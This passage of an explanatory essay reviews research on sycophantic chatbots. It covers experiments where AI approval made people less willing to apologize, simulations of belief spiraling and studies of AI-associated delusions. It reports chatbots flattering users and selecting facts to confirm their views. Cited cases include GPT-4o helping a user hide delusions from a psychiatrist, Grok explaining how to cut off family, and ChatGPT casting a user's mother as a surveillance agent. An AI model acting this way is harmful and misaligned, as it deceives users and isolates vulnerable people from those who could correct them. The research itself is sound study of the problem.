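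The 39% and 87% are based only on answers that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user did, which excludes most answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the full counts. Humans endorsed the user's actions in 12% of all answers, GPT-4o in 19% and GPT-5 in 39%. Humans explicitly rejected them in 19%, GPT-4o in 2% and GPT-5 in 4%. GPT-4o therefore differed from human advisers mainly by almost never telling people they were wrong. The human answers came from newspaper columnists and popular Reddit comments, which may be blunter than a friend would be.

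In the second stage, 2,405 Americans took part in three experiments. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The forum had judged the person in each scenario to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had not. In one scenario, the person had announced a pregnancy at the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. In the third experiment, people described a real conflict of their own in eight messages to a live chatbot. The researchers had told the chatbot to regard the user's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or the opposite.

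Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behavior. The table shows how approval changed these ratings compared with disapproval.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
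| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. In the live chat, participants who read approval believed 25% more strongly that they were right and were 10% less willing to make amends. Participants also wrote letters to the other person. Of those who had read disapproval, 75% apologized or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. The letters are useful evidence because they show whether people would write an apology, though nobody had to send one.

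People also preferred the chatbot that took their side. In the live chat, they rated its answer quality and moral integrity 9% higher and its competence 8% higher. They were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

The apologies were probably weaker partly because the approving chatbot discussed the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies. Participants don't seem to have noticed that its view was one-sided. In their written comments, 7% of those who used the approving chatbot called it objective, fair or unbiased, about the same as the 8% of those who used the disapproving one. In the second experiment, approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective.

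### What the experiments can't separate

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval rather than with a balanced answer, so part of the measured effect may come from the disapproving replies. This matters most in the live chat, where the researchers deliberately asked about conflicts in which either side could have a reasonable case and which no forum had judged. Some participants were presumably in the right. A chatbot that insisted they had behaved unacceptably would have misled them, and any extra willingness to apologize would have been a mistake.

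The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral answers as approval. The approving chatbot also resembled real products. When the researchers gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5, both models endorsed users at rates much closer to the approving chatbot's than to the disapproving one's. Newer models may behave differently.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments on political opinions that included a neutral comparison. In the first, participants discussed gun control with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that disagreed or one without special instructions, while a control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. A second experiment, with 1,019 people, covered other political issues. According to Batista and Griffiths' summary, brief conversations with an agreeing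 chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterward, and they considered the agreeing chatbot's answers better.

### Does a warm tone make agreement more persuasive?

The first of the *Science* experiments varied tone and opinion separately, so it compares their effects most directly. Each person read one of four replies: warm approval, neutral approval, warm disapproval or neutral disapproval. The warm replies were informal and personal, with phrases such as "Hey there". People who read an approving reply rated themselves about two points higher on how right they had been than people who read a disapproving one. Tone had no significant effect on that rating or on people's willingness to make amends, and it didn't significantly change the effect of approval.

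Approval raised people's trust in the adviser's moral integrity, but less so when the reply was warm. In the estimates from the 2025 version, a warm tone raised this trust by about 0.4 points when the adviser disapproved and lowered it by about 0.2 when the adviser approved. A friendly manner may therefore help an adviser who disapproves more than one who approves, but the effect is small and comes from a single experiment.

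People also rated a reply as better and more trustworthy when it was labelled as human-written, but it changed their judgement just as much when it was labelled as AI-written. How much people trust an adviser therefore does not reliably show how much it influences them.

Warmth differs from matching, since a warm reply to a curt user does not mirror the user's tone. A full test would have to vary both whether the assistant copies the user's style and whether it agrees with the user, and none of these experiments did. They do suggest that making a chatbot less friendly would not prevent its approval from swaying people.

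### What people like and what helps them

People may prefer an answer that takes their side over one that would help them more, so developers who train models on users' ratings may reinforce the agreement. Ahmed, a University of Toronto researcher quoted by WYSU (2026), warns that people who receive constant validation "do not question their own decisions" and are "getting addicted to AI". The *Science* experiments support the first concern better than the second, because they measured what people intended to do after a single session, not whether they returned to the assistant.

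Tone doesn't always create the same conflict. In the navigation study, people were more satisfied and more successful with the friendly chatbot than with the curt one. But satisfaction was a poor measure of success. People who had found the embassy were not significantly more satisfied than those who had picked the wrong building, perhaps because nobody told them whether they were right. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied on average but less likely to succeed.

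Participants in the live chat also stated these preferences before learning that the researchers had decided in advance which side the chatbot would take. Someone who wants an honest opinion and believes they have received one will rate it highly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might like the approving chatbot less if they knew what it was doing, much as they lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere, but they didn't test this. If they are right, the conflict arises partly because people mistake approval for the honesty they want.

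Defenders of agreeable chatbots often argue that people sometimes need validation. Someone who has just lost a job may want comfort before advice, and someone who habitually takes the blame may need to hear that a quarrel was not their fault. The experiments don't refute this, because they excluded serious cases such as physical abuse, where urging the user to apologize could do harm, and they didn't measure whether approval relieved anyone's distress.

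But comforting someone doesn't require approving of what they did. Both live chatbots had instructions to be polite, respectful and empathic, and to acknowledge the user's feelings where appropriate. Their instructions differed only in the view the chatbot should take of the user's actions, so the results are evidence against automatic approval but don't count against a kind tone. An assistant could tell the colleague who is "really worried" about the price rise that the worry is understandable, without agreeing that the price should stay at $50.

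Going along with the user is also often right in creative work, as Batista and Griffiths note. If the manager wants a slogan in a style they already like, an assistant that keeps suggesting other styles is a nuisance.

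## Can one person and one chatbot form an echo chamber?

People commonly use "echo chamber" for any setting in which they mostly hear their own views. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, uses the term only where members have learned to distrust outsiders. Nguyen's main example is the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose attacks on the "mainstream media" gave listeners a reason to dismiss a contrary report before they had read it. If other voices are merely missing, often by accident, as when someone gets all their news from friends with similar politics, Nguyen calls the setting an epistemic bubble. New information can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber whose members expect outsiders to lie.

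An assistant that gives the manager only the evidence for charging $55 creates a bubble. The survey is still in the sheet, and a colleague who mentions it could change the manager's mind. If the assistant also suggested that the colleague was too timid to judge prices, the result would be closer to an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense. Nguyen's definition also requires a community with shared core beliefs, and one person and a program are hardly a community. But Nguyen has also described "personal" echo chambers, which well-meaning individuals can build in areas where nobody can test who is an expert, possibly including morality and art. A quarrel with a friend fits that description better than a price rise, because the firm will eventually see how many customers leave.

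In a bubble, people can also become too confident because they mistake repetition for confirmation. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of someone who reads several copies of the same newspaper and becomes surer of the headline with each one. Agreement is evidence only if it adds something to the original claim. An assistant that restates the manager's opinion in better prose adds no evidence either, but the repetition is harder to recognize.

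### A simulated user who reasons perfectly

In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office tasks. Torres had no history of mental illness, but within weeks believed that the universe was false and that escaping it meant "unplugging" from reality. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, ask whether a user has to reason badly for something like this to happen. They simulate a user who follows Bayes' rule exactly and wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation, they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

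1. The user voices an opinion. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time and says the opposite 30% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, comparable to two news headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the true answer and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. If it is impartial, it picks one of the two facts at random. If it is sycophantic, it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent the claim.
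4. The user updates their belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

A fact that supports an answer is 1.5 times as likely if that answer is true (3/5 divided by 2/5). Each message therefore multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other, and a message for one side cancels a message for the other:

> new odds = old odds × 1.5ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of messages supporting an answer minus the number opposing it. For a user who starts undecided, the numbers are:

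| Net confirming messages | Odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 11 | 86 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

Each confirmation makes another more likely. After one confirming message, the user is 60% sure of their opinion and so more likely to voice it in the next round, when a sycophantic chatbot will confirm it again. The chatbot supports whatever the user said last, without any plan to persuade them.

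Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how many users ever became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. With an impartial chatbot, hardly any did. To become that sure, a user would have to hear 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones, and the chance of that is (2/3)¹², or 0.8%, even in an endless conversation. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, half did. Such a chatbot provides no information about vaccines, so users are equally likely to drift toward either answer. As in Batista and Griffiths' experiment with number sequences, users become more certain without becoming more accurate as a group.

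The rate was significantly above the impartial baseline even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also misled users, but less often at every level, so following the user's opinion does harm beyond that of the false claims alone.

### Misleading with true facts

In the simulations, users became certain of something false less often when the chatbot was prevented from inventing anything, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot. This was because a sycophantic chatbot could still choose which true fact to report.

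The chance that both facts in a round support the truth is .6 × .6, or 36%. In the other 64% of rounds, the chatbot has at least one misleading fact to offer a user who says vaccines are dangerous. An impartial chatbot would offer one only 40% of the time. A user who says vaccines are safe hears a misleading fact only when both facts mislead, which happens in .4 × .4, or 16%, of rounds. If *q* is the user's belief in the falsehood and the chatbot always selects in this way, then

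> chance that the next fact misleads = .64q + .16(1 − q)

For an undecided user, this chance is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot, so the conversation at first tends to move the user toward the truth. But the chance passes 50% once the user is about 71% sure of the falsehood, and seeing three more misleading facts than accurate ones is enough to make them that sure. From then on, the conversation tends to push the user further from the truth, although every statement in it is correct.

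Another remedy is to warn people about sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often its replies are sycophantic. This user estimates both the chatbot's bias and the safety of vaccines. False certainty became much rarer at every level of sycophancy. A chatbot that invented evidence most of the time was fairly harmless, because its replies followed the user's opinions so closely that the user noticed. But false certainty remained significantly above the baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. When the chatbot reported only true facts, false certainty kept rising with sycophancy, and warned users were misled more often than when the chatbot invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected facts show fewer signs of bias than invented ones.

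Knowing about the bias does not remove the danger, because a run of agreeable replies could mean either that the chatbot is flattering the user or that the user is right. Chandra and colleagues compare this with a well-known result in economics about a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Each incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all of them, or 60% of defendants, despite knowing how the investigation works and calculating correctly.

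Understanding how the chatbot works does limit the damage. If an undecided user has an accurate picture of it, the laws of probability cap their chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood at 1 in 99, averaged over all the levels of bias the user considered possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

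### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated user hears about vaccines only from the chatbot. Suppose the user also read impartial news and gave it the same weight. If the user keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous, each message from the fact-selecting chatbot is 64% likely to mislead them and 36% likely to inform them, which moves them an average of .28 steps toward the falsehood. An impartial headline moves them .20 steps back. One headline per message would slow the drift to .08 steps per message, and two would reverse it. A chatbot that invents its evidence moves the same user a full step every time, so reversing that drift would take more than five headlines per message.

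The chatbot in the simulation also never runs out of new facts. Perhaps only half a dozen facts are relevant to the manager's question about the $55 price, and once an assistant has given them all, it has to repeat itself. An ideal reasoner wouldn't count the same fact twice, and a user who became more certain with every repetition would be making the newspaper mistake. The simulation therefore can't explain why a long conversation about very little evidence would lead to certainty.

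It is also unclear how often real chatbots behave like the simulated one. As an order-of-magnitude estimate, Chandra and colleagues cite a rate of 50–70% for leading models, measured with SycEval, a test with mathematical and medical questions. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the same test, models gave up a correct answer to agree with a user's mistake in only about 15% of cases. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot selects evidence to please someone during an ordinary conversation.

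Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot, but this holds only for people who start from the reasoner's assumptions. The first simulated user has to trust the chatbot fully and adjust their belief by the full factor of 1.5 each time. A stubborn person who pays little attention to chatbots reasons less well but would be harder to mislead.

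### Which side moves?

In an early experiment on chatbots and echo chambers in 2024, Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao found that people asked more one-sided questions when they searched the web through a chatbot than when they used a conventional search engine. A chatbot that shared their opinion made this worse. The users were contributing to the echo chamber themselves, since even an honest answer to a one-sided question may leave out the other side.

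Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured how the opinions of both the person and the chatbot changed during a conversation. They asked 266 American adults for their opinion on one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should track children by GPS. Two groups then debated a version of GPT-4o instructed to argue the opposite view, for at least ten minutes. In one of these groups, the chatbot also had personal details about the participant. A control group read a fixed statement of the opposing view and could search the web. The table shows the average change in each side's opinion on a five-point scale.

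| Group | People | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Chatbot with personal details | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated a chatbot showed no statistically significant change in opinion compared with the control group. The chatbots' stated positions shifted much more, typically from firm opposition to near neutral. The gap between participants and the standard chatbot shrank from 3.5 points to 1.7. Participants noticed that the chatbot had moved closer to their view but underestimated how much.

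The result suggests how a conversation can lose its opposing view without anyone deliberately removing it. But it doesn't prove that the chatbots were following their users. The researchers assigned GPT-4o an extreme position at the start of each debate, so a gradual return to its usual balanced answers would look the same as a concession. Jiang and colleagues also conclude that personal details amplified the movement on both sides. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the overall shift, because the difference between the two chatbots was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

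These conversations also differ from Chandra's simulation in that the chatbots started out disagreeing and the participants hardly changed their minds. That is some evidence that people are stubborn, but it isn't evidence of how they respond when a chatbot agrees with them from the start. In the single-session experiments on agreement, people became surer that they were right. Nobody has yet run a controlled experiment over the weeks or months an echo chamber would presumably take to form.

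### Delusional conversations

In the most extreme cases, users come to believe things that are impossible or wildly implausible. The press calls this "AI psychosis", but researchers often prefer "AI-associated delusions" because most reported cases involve false beliefs without hallucinations or disordered thinking. Common delusions are that the user has had a spiritual revelation, that the chatbot is conscious, or that it returns the user's love.

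Nobody knows how many people are affected. Au Yeung and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. This doesn't mean ChatGPT made them ill, because delusions are fairly common in the general population and people who have them use chatbots too.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány et al., 2026) proposes that the user and the chatbot strengthen each other's statements in a loop, which it calls bidirectional belief amplification. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore et al., 2026) looked for this loop in 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labeled 15% of the users' messages and 29% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

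Mehta and colleagues then estimated how much each delusional message raised the chance of later ones. They allowed for four kinds of influence, each with its own initial strength and half-life, the number of turns it takes for half of the effect to fade. Effects can add up if new delusional messages arrive before the effects of earlier ones have faded. They measured strength in log-odds and counted only the turns of the speaker being influenced.

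| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user had a very strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect was almost gone a few turns later. The chatbot's own earlier delusional messages affected its replies less at first but for much longer. On average, they tripled the odds that a chatbot message would endorse a delusion, while the user's messages raised those odds by only 27%. The chatbot's influence raised the odds that a user's message would be delusional by 46%, and the user's own earlier messages raised them by 48%. Users influenced their own later messages about as strongly and for about as long as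 the chatbot influenced its own, but they wrote fewer delusional messages, so less influence accumulated.

If this is right, "echo" describes only part of what happens. The user's statement introduces the delusion, and the chatbot's own replies then sustain it, because they remain in the context and a model tends to continue what its context contains. A user who has second thoughts and writes a sober message may get an answer based mostly on what the chatbot said earlier.

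The logs can't establish that these influences are causal. Mehta and colleagues show that the chatbot's earlier messages help predict the user's later ones, beyond what the user's own history predicts. But if a conversation stays on the theory that the chatbot is conscious for a whole evening, each message will help predict the next even if neither side influences the other. The study may also overestimate how long influence lasts, because the model that labeled each message also saw the three before it, which could make neighboring labels more alike. Most of the 19 users came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the results may not apply to other users.

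Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested how earlier turns in a conversation affect a chatbot's answers. One researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn user, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. By the end, Lee believed reality was a computer simulation, and the chatbot had adopted a name and claimed to be conscious. The researchers then gave five models either none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, presenting the chatbot's turns as the model's own. Each model answered the same worrying messages from Lee, and human raters scored the answers from 0 to 3 on risky behaviors such as accepting the delusion or adding to it.

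GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 without history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier with more history, and Grok 4.1 Fast was risky from the first message. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant averaged 0.26 and 0.12, and they intervened more when they had seen more of the conversation. They often took responsibility for the earlier replies before disagreeing with them, so that Lee would not feel betrayed. So a long delusional history doesn't force a model to continue in the same way. All five models are about a year old or older, and the researchers collected only one answer for most combinations, but the gap between the two groups of models was large.

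Some of the replies went beyond omitting other views and helped Lee avoid people who might offer them. When Lee asked about hiding the simulation theory from a psychiatrist, GPT-4o approved and called their conversation a "sanctuary" where Lee could explore without being misunderstood. When Lee proposed cutting off family, Grok gave instructions for blocking messages and changing phone numbers. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes a case from press reports in which a man's mother became angry when he switched off their shared printer. ChatGPT reportedly told him that her reaction was "aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset". This gave him a reason to distrust the person best placed to contradict him, which is what Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber requires. Ordinary one-sided advice gives no such reason for distrust and is better described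 as a bubble.

The user's vulnerability probably matters too. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) had a language model imitate Reddit users in 34-turn conversations with three chatbots. Language typical of delusions increased when the model imitated people who often posted in forums about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences, but stayed level or declined when it imitated people from forums about topics such as cooking and engineering. However, language models tend to continue whatever a conversation contains, so real people might not have followed the chatbots as far as the simulated users did.

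### The amplification spiral

Augustin, Pollak and Morrin propose that three chatbot behaviors combine in these conversations to form an "amplification spiral". The first is linguistic alignment, or copying the user's words and grammar. The second is hyperpersonalized generation, or building new material from the user's history and ideas. In one reported case, a user asked ChatGPT to examine a Chinese restaurant receipt for hidden messages, and it claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend and intelligence agencies. The third is sycophancy, which here means validating the user's beliefs without testing them against reality.

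Augustin and colleagues propose that style mirroring may play a role in forming beliefs, but the evidence for this is thin. They cite several studies that measured how closely models copy words and grammar, including those by Blevins and Kandra. These studies show that copying happens, but they do not show that it makes anyone more convinced. Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether stronger linguistic alignment makes delusions more likely, and they present the whole spiral as a hypothesis.

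They also point to semantic leakage, in which a word in the prompt affects an unrelated part of the answer. Asked to complete "He likes yellow. He works as a…", GPT-4o wrote "school bus driver". Similarly, a user who describes coincidences as "signals" might get an answer full of transmitters and codes, even from a model with no tendency to agree. But leaking an association is different from endorsing a belief, and the example doesn't show that users believe what leaks.

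One answer in Nicholls's experiment comes closer to showing harm from copied style. The user asked for help to "hold the categories" in a message made up of loose, incoherent associations, which are typical of some forms of psychosis. Grok replied in the same style, with lines about watercolor gods and leaking Thursdays, and encouraged the user to let go. The style was itself a symptom, so plain, orderly sentences would have been safer. But Grok also endorsed the loss of control, and a single answer can't show how much harm the style and the endorsement would each do.

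Other results from the same experiment suggest that a friendly, flattering manner is not the main danger. GPT-4o was the least warm of the five models and only mildly flattering, but it was among the riskiest because it accepted Lee's claims as true. Across all the answers, neither warmth nor praise was consistently correlated with risk. This agrees with the experiments on personal conflicts, where approval changed people's judgement but a warm tone did not.

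### When chatbots disagree

Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. This worked partly because the chatbot tailored its arguments to the reasons each person gave.

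The experiment shows that talking to a chatbot about a strange belief doesn't necessarily reinforce it. But it can't show what a chatbot does by default, because the researchers had told the chatbot to change people's minds. The answers Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave Lee are better evidence of that, because those models had no special instructions and still challenged the delusion.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which people resisted opposing views less when they came from a chatbot than from another person, because they considered the chatbot less biased and less intent on persuading them. Preliminary evidence also suggests that such messages reduce hostility toward people on the other side. But the same trust would also make a chatbot more convincing when it agrees with people.

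Another objection to the idea of an echo chamber is that chatbots have slants of their own. According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, most larger models lean slightly left on average, although the same model can lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights. A conservative user may therefore hear more opposing views than a liberal one. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu similarly found that ChatGPT's answers to a neutral user most resembled those it gave to an invented Democrat. But a model with a slant can still move from its own position toward each user's, as the chatbots in Jiang's debates may have done. If millions of people get the same slant, their opinions may also become more alike, which is a different problem from each person hearing only their own.

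The strongest objection is that few people rely on a single source. The manager will hear from the colleague, the board and eventually the customers, and Chandra's calculations show that a modest number of impartial facts can outweigh a chatbot that only selects true ones. Allan Brooks became convinced during long conversations with ChatGPT that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. He suspected at times that it was flattering him but carried on. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, finally changed his mind by telling him that the discovery was almost certainly not real.

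A second chatbot helps only if it answers independently of the first. If Brooks had pasted ChatGPT's praise into Gemini and asked it to build on the idea, Gemini would have started with ChatGPT's conclusion in its context. Heavy users may also seek such checks less often than others. Augustin and colleagues summarize an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found that users whose beliefs Claude had validated tended to build on those beliefs and look for more validation, and rarely used Claude to test whether the beliefs were true. Outside sources also help only if the user still trusts them. Brooks took Gemini's answer seriously, but someone who has come to see a worried mother as part of a surveillance operation will take her objections as further proof.

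## How can an assistant keep the user's format and still judge independently?

Ideally, the user decides what an answer looks like and the evidence decides what it concludes. The manager who sent clipped bullets about the $55 price could get this back:

> - break-even: 9% churn (181 customers)
> - last time: 3% churn, but that rise was 5% and this one is 10%
> - survey: 12% would look elsewhere; rival still at $50
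> - verdict: unclear. Try $55 on new customers first

The assistant could answer the colleague who wrote an anxious paragraph with a paragraph that acknowledges the worry, then gives the same threshold, evidence and verdict. It would then be adapting each answer to its reader without adopting the reader's opinion.

An assistant that adapts to a user's format doesn't automatically keep its judgment independent. Ranaldi and Pucci (2026) point out in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy* that adapting to users' styles and preferences makes models useful but can also turn into sycophancy. Some evidence suggests that models copy layout and opinions through different mechanisms, so reducing one needn't reduce the other. However, experiments on remedies for sycophancy usually measure only agreement, not whether the answer still suits the user's style.

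### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Users may ask for blunt or harsh feedback. Claude may choose what to emphasize and frame bad news with compassion, but it should not mislead people. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is more specific about disagreement. Its 2025 versions say that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrased it. If the user states an opinion, the assistant may acknowledge it or sympathize, but should not change its position just to agree.

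Both companies let users influence tone much more than substance. OpenAI's rule is easier to test, because anyone can rephrase a question and compare the facts in the two answers. Anthropic's relies more on the model's judgement. The freedom to choose what to emphasize needs particular care, because a model could emphasize costs when answering the manager and the survey when answering the colleague, and still mirror each of them while being diplomatic and accurate.

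The simplest way to get a particular layout is to ask for it, so that the model doesn't have to infer it from the message. Anthropic advises developers to describe the format they want instead of the one they don't want, for example "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs" rather than "no Markdown". A manager can ask for "four bullets" without giving any hint about the price.

### What users can do

The most direct remedy is for the user to leave their opinion out. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions between two reasonable options, such as two names for a cat. Putting "I've settled on Luna" before "Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, with increases in 105 of the models. The manager should therefore delete "price overdue for correction", "go to $55 in Jan" and the "only" in "only 3% churn".

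A user who withholds an opinion may also withhold useful information. If the manager expects customers to stay because several have said so, the manager would do better to paste in their emails than to write "I think they'll accept it". Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four small open models a note that could correct a wrong answer. They introduced it either as a reference note or with the words "I think". All four models corrected themselves less often when the note appeared to be the user's own claim. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correction rate fell from 61% to 54%.

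Users can also ask a question instead of making an assertion. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that models were more sycophantic in response to assertions than to questions, and that sycophancy rose with the certainty the user expressed. In the same study, having models turn statements into questions before answering reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling them not to be sycophantic. But answering the rewritten question may not give the user what they wanted, such as sympathy.

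"Will customers accept $55?" works better than "I'm convinced customers will accept $55. Am I right?" because it removes the conviction. Adding a question mark isn't enough, since the question about Luna had one too. Sounding unsure may not help either. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?". Part of that gap may be reasonable, because a model can agree that either name might be better. But many newer models that resisted "right?" still agreed with a user who had stated a preference, so resistance to one leading phrase doesn't show that a model is independent.

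Attributing the opinion to someone else can weaken its influence, as the earlier comparisons of "I believe" with "they believe" suggest. But the other person should not sound like an authority. Models tend to follow credible sources more than users, so "a pricing consultant recommends $55" could make the problem worse. In personal matters, pretending to be an observer may also lead the assistant to give advice that suits an observer rather than the person who has to act.

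A user who wants to know the arguments can ask for the strongest case on each side before asking for a recommendation. Asking for only one side is risky, since Adas and colleagues found that the verdict often followed the side the user had requested. Asking for both sides makes omissions less likely, but it can make a weak case look as good as a strong one, so the request should allow the assistant to say that one side has little support. Demanding harsh criticism instead can lead a model to dismiss a sound result.

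In a long conversation, it may help to check a claim in a new chat. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) tested several mid-conversation corrections with simulated users, including telling the model to "be honest" and asking it to assess its own behavior. The models pushed back, then returned to affirming the user's claims within a few turns. When Luthra showed them the same claims outside the conversation, they criticized them correctly. The tests were small and mostly on Claude Haiku 5.5, and Luthra's explanation, that the earlier affirming answers outweighed the correction, is untested. Still, pasting a claim into a new chat without the assistant's earlier praise takes little effort, though the user has to supply any relevant background again.

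A general instruction such as "don't just agree with me" can also make a model less likely to follow trustworthy sources. Shapira and colleagues gave models standing instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user. The models then adopted fewer suggestions from the user, but also fewer from sources described as trustworthy. Among the leading models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Half of the suggestions were wrong, so some of this extra caution was useful, but an instruction about the user ideally shouldn't change how a model responds to a source such as a textbook.

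### What product designers can change

People forget to phrase requests carefully, and they can't easily remove an opinion that the service has stored. *Recalling Too Well* tested three changes to Mem0, a commercial memory system that reduces conversations to short snippets about the user. In the main test, a simulated user defended a mistaken view about a moral dilemma, and the model later judged the dilemma. The table shows how often the model switched to the user's view after judging correctly without any context. The last column gives the model's accuracy on a separate test of remembering long conversations.

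| Memory given to the model | Adopted the mistake | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Snippets with a warning that they may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Snippets drawn from the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The prose summaries were about as short as ordinary memories, so the improvement didn't come from storing more text. Keeping the assistant's objections appears to matter more than warning the model about the user's beliefs. Even so, the error rate with the summaries was about twice the 6.1% rate with the full conversation.

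Neither of the two best methods is ready for general use. To make Mem0 store the assistant's messages, the researchers labeled them as the user's. Mem0 then often recorded the mistake and its correction as one contradictory opinion held by the user. The summaries had no way to reconcile old information with new, so they would probably get worse as conversations accumulated. A better memory system would record who said each thing and when.

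Users can help by saying when they have changed their minds. When the simulated user accepted the assistant's criticism before the earlier conversation ended, the rate for ordinary Mem0 snippets fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

Designers could also store style preferences separately from beliefs. The service could add "prefers short bullets" to every request and "wants higher prices" only when the manager's wishes are relevant. This design still needs a direct test, but indirect evidence supports it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a user's profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average. A long analytical text with no personal content slightly lowered inappropriate agreement, so length alone doesn't explain the rise.

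Hiding a user's beliefs from the model can make its answers less accurate when those beliefs are correct. In *Recalling Too Well*, accurate beliefs from earlier conversations led models to correct their answers to between 38% and 43% of the science questions they had first got wrong. A strict filter would prevent some of these corrections and remove information about what the user values.

When a stored preference conflicts with the evidence, the assistant can at least report the conflict. In Zhao and colleagues' finance tests, models also received the misleading preferences through a tool, much as they would from a real memory system. Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026) reports that this usually reduced accuracy less than putting the preferences in the prompt, but the models' wrong answers hardly ever mentioned the conflict. A note such as "Your profile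 favors a rise, but the figures are inconclusive" would make the influence visible, though such notes would soon become tiresome if they appeared on every answer.

A template can make room for disagreement too. The manager's memo could have these fields:

- evidence for the rise
- evidence against the rise, or "none found"
- estimate and how sure the assistant is of it
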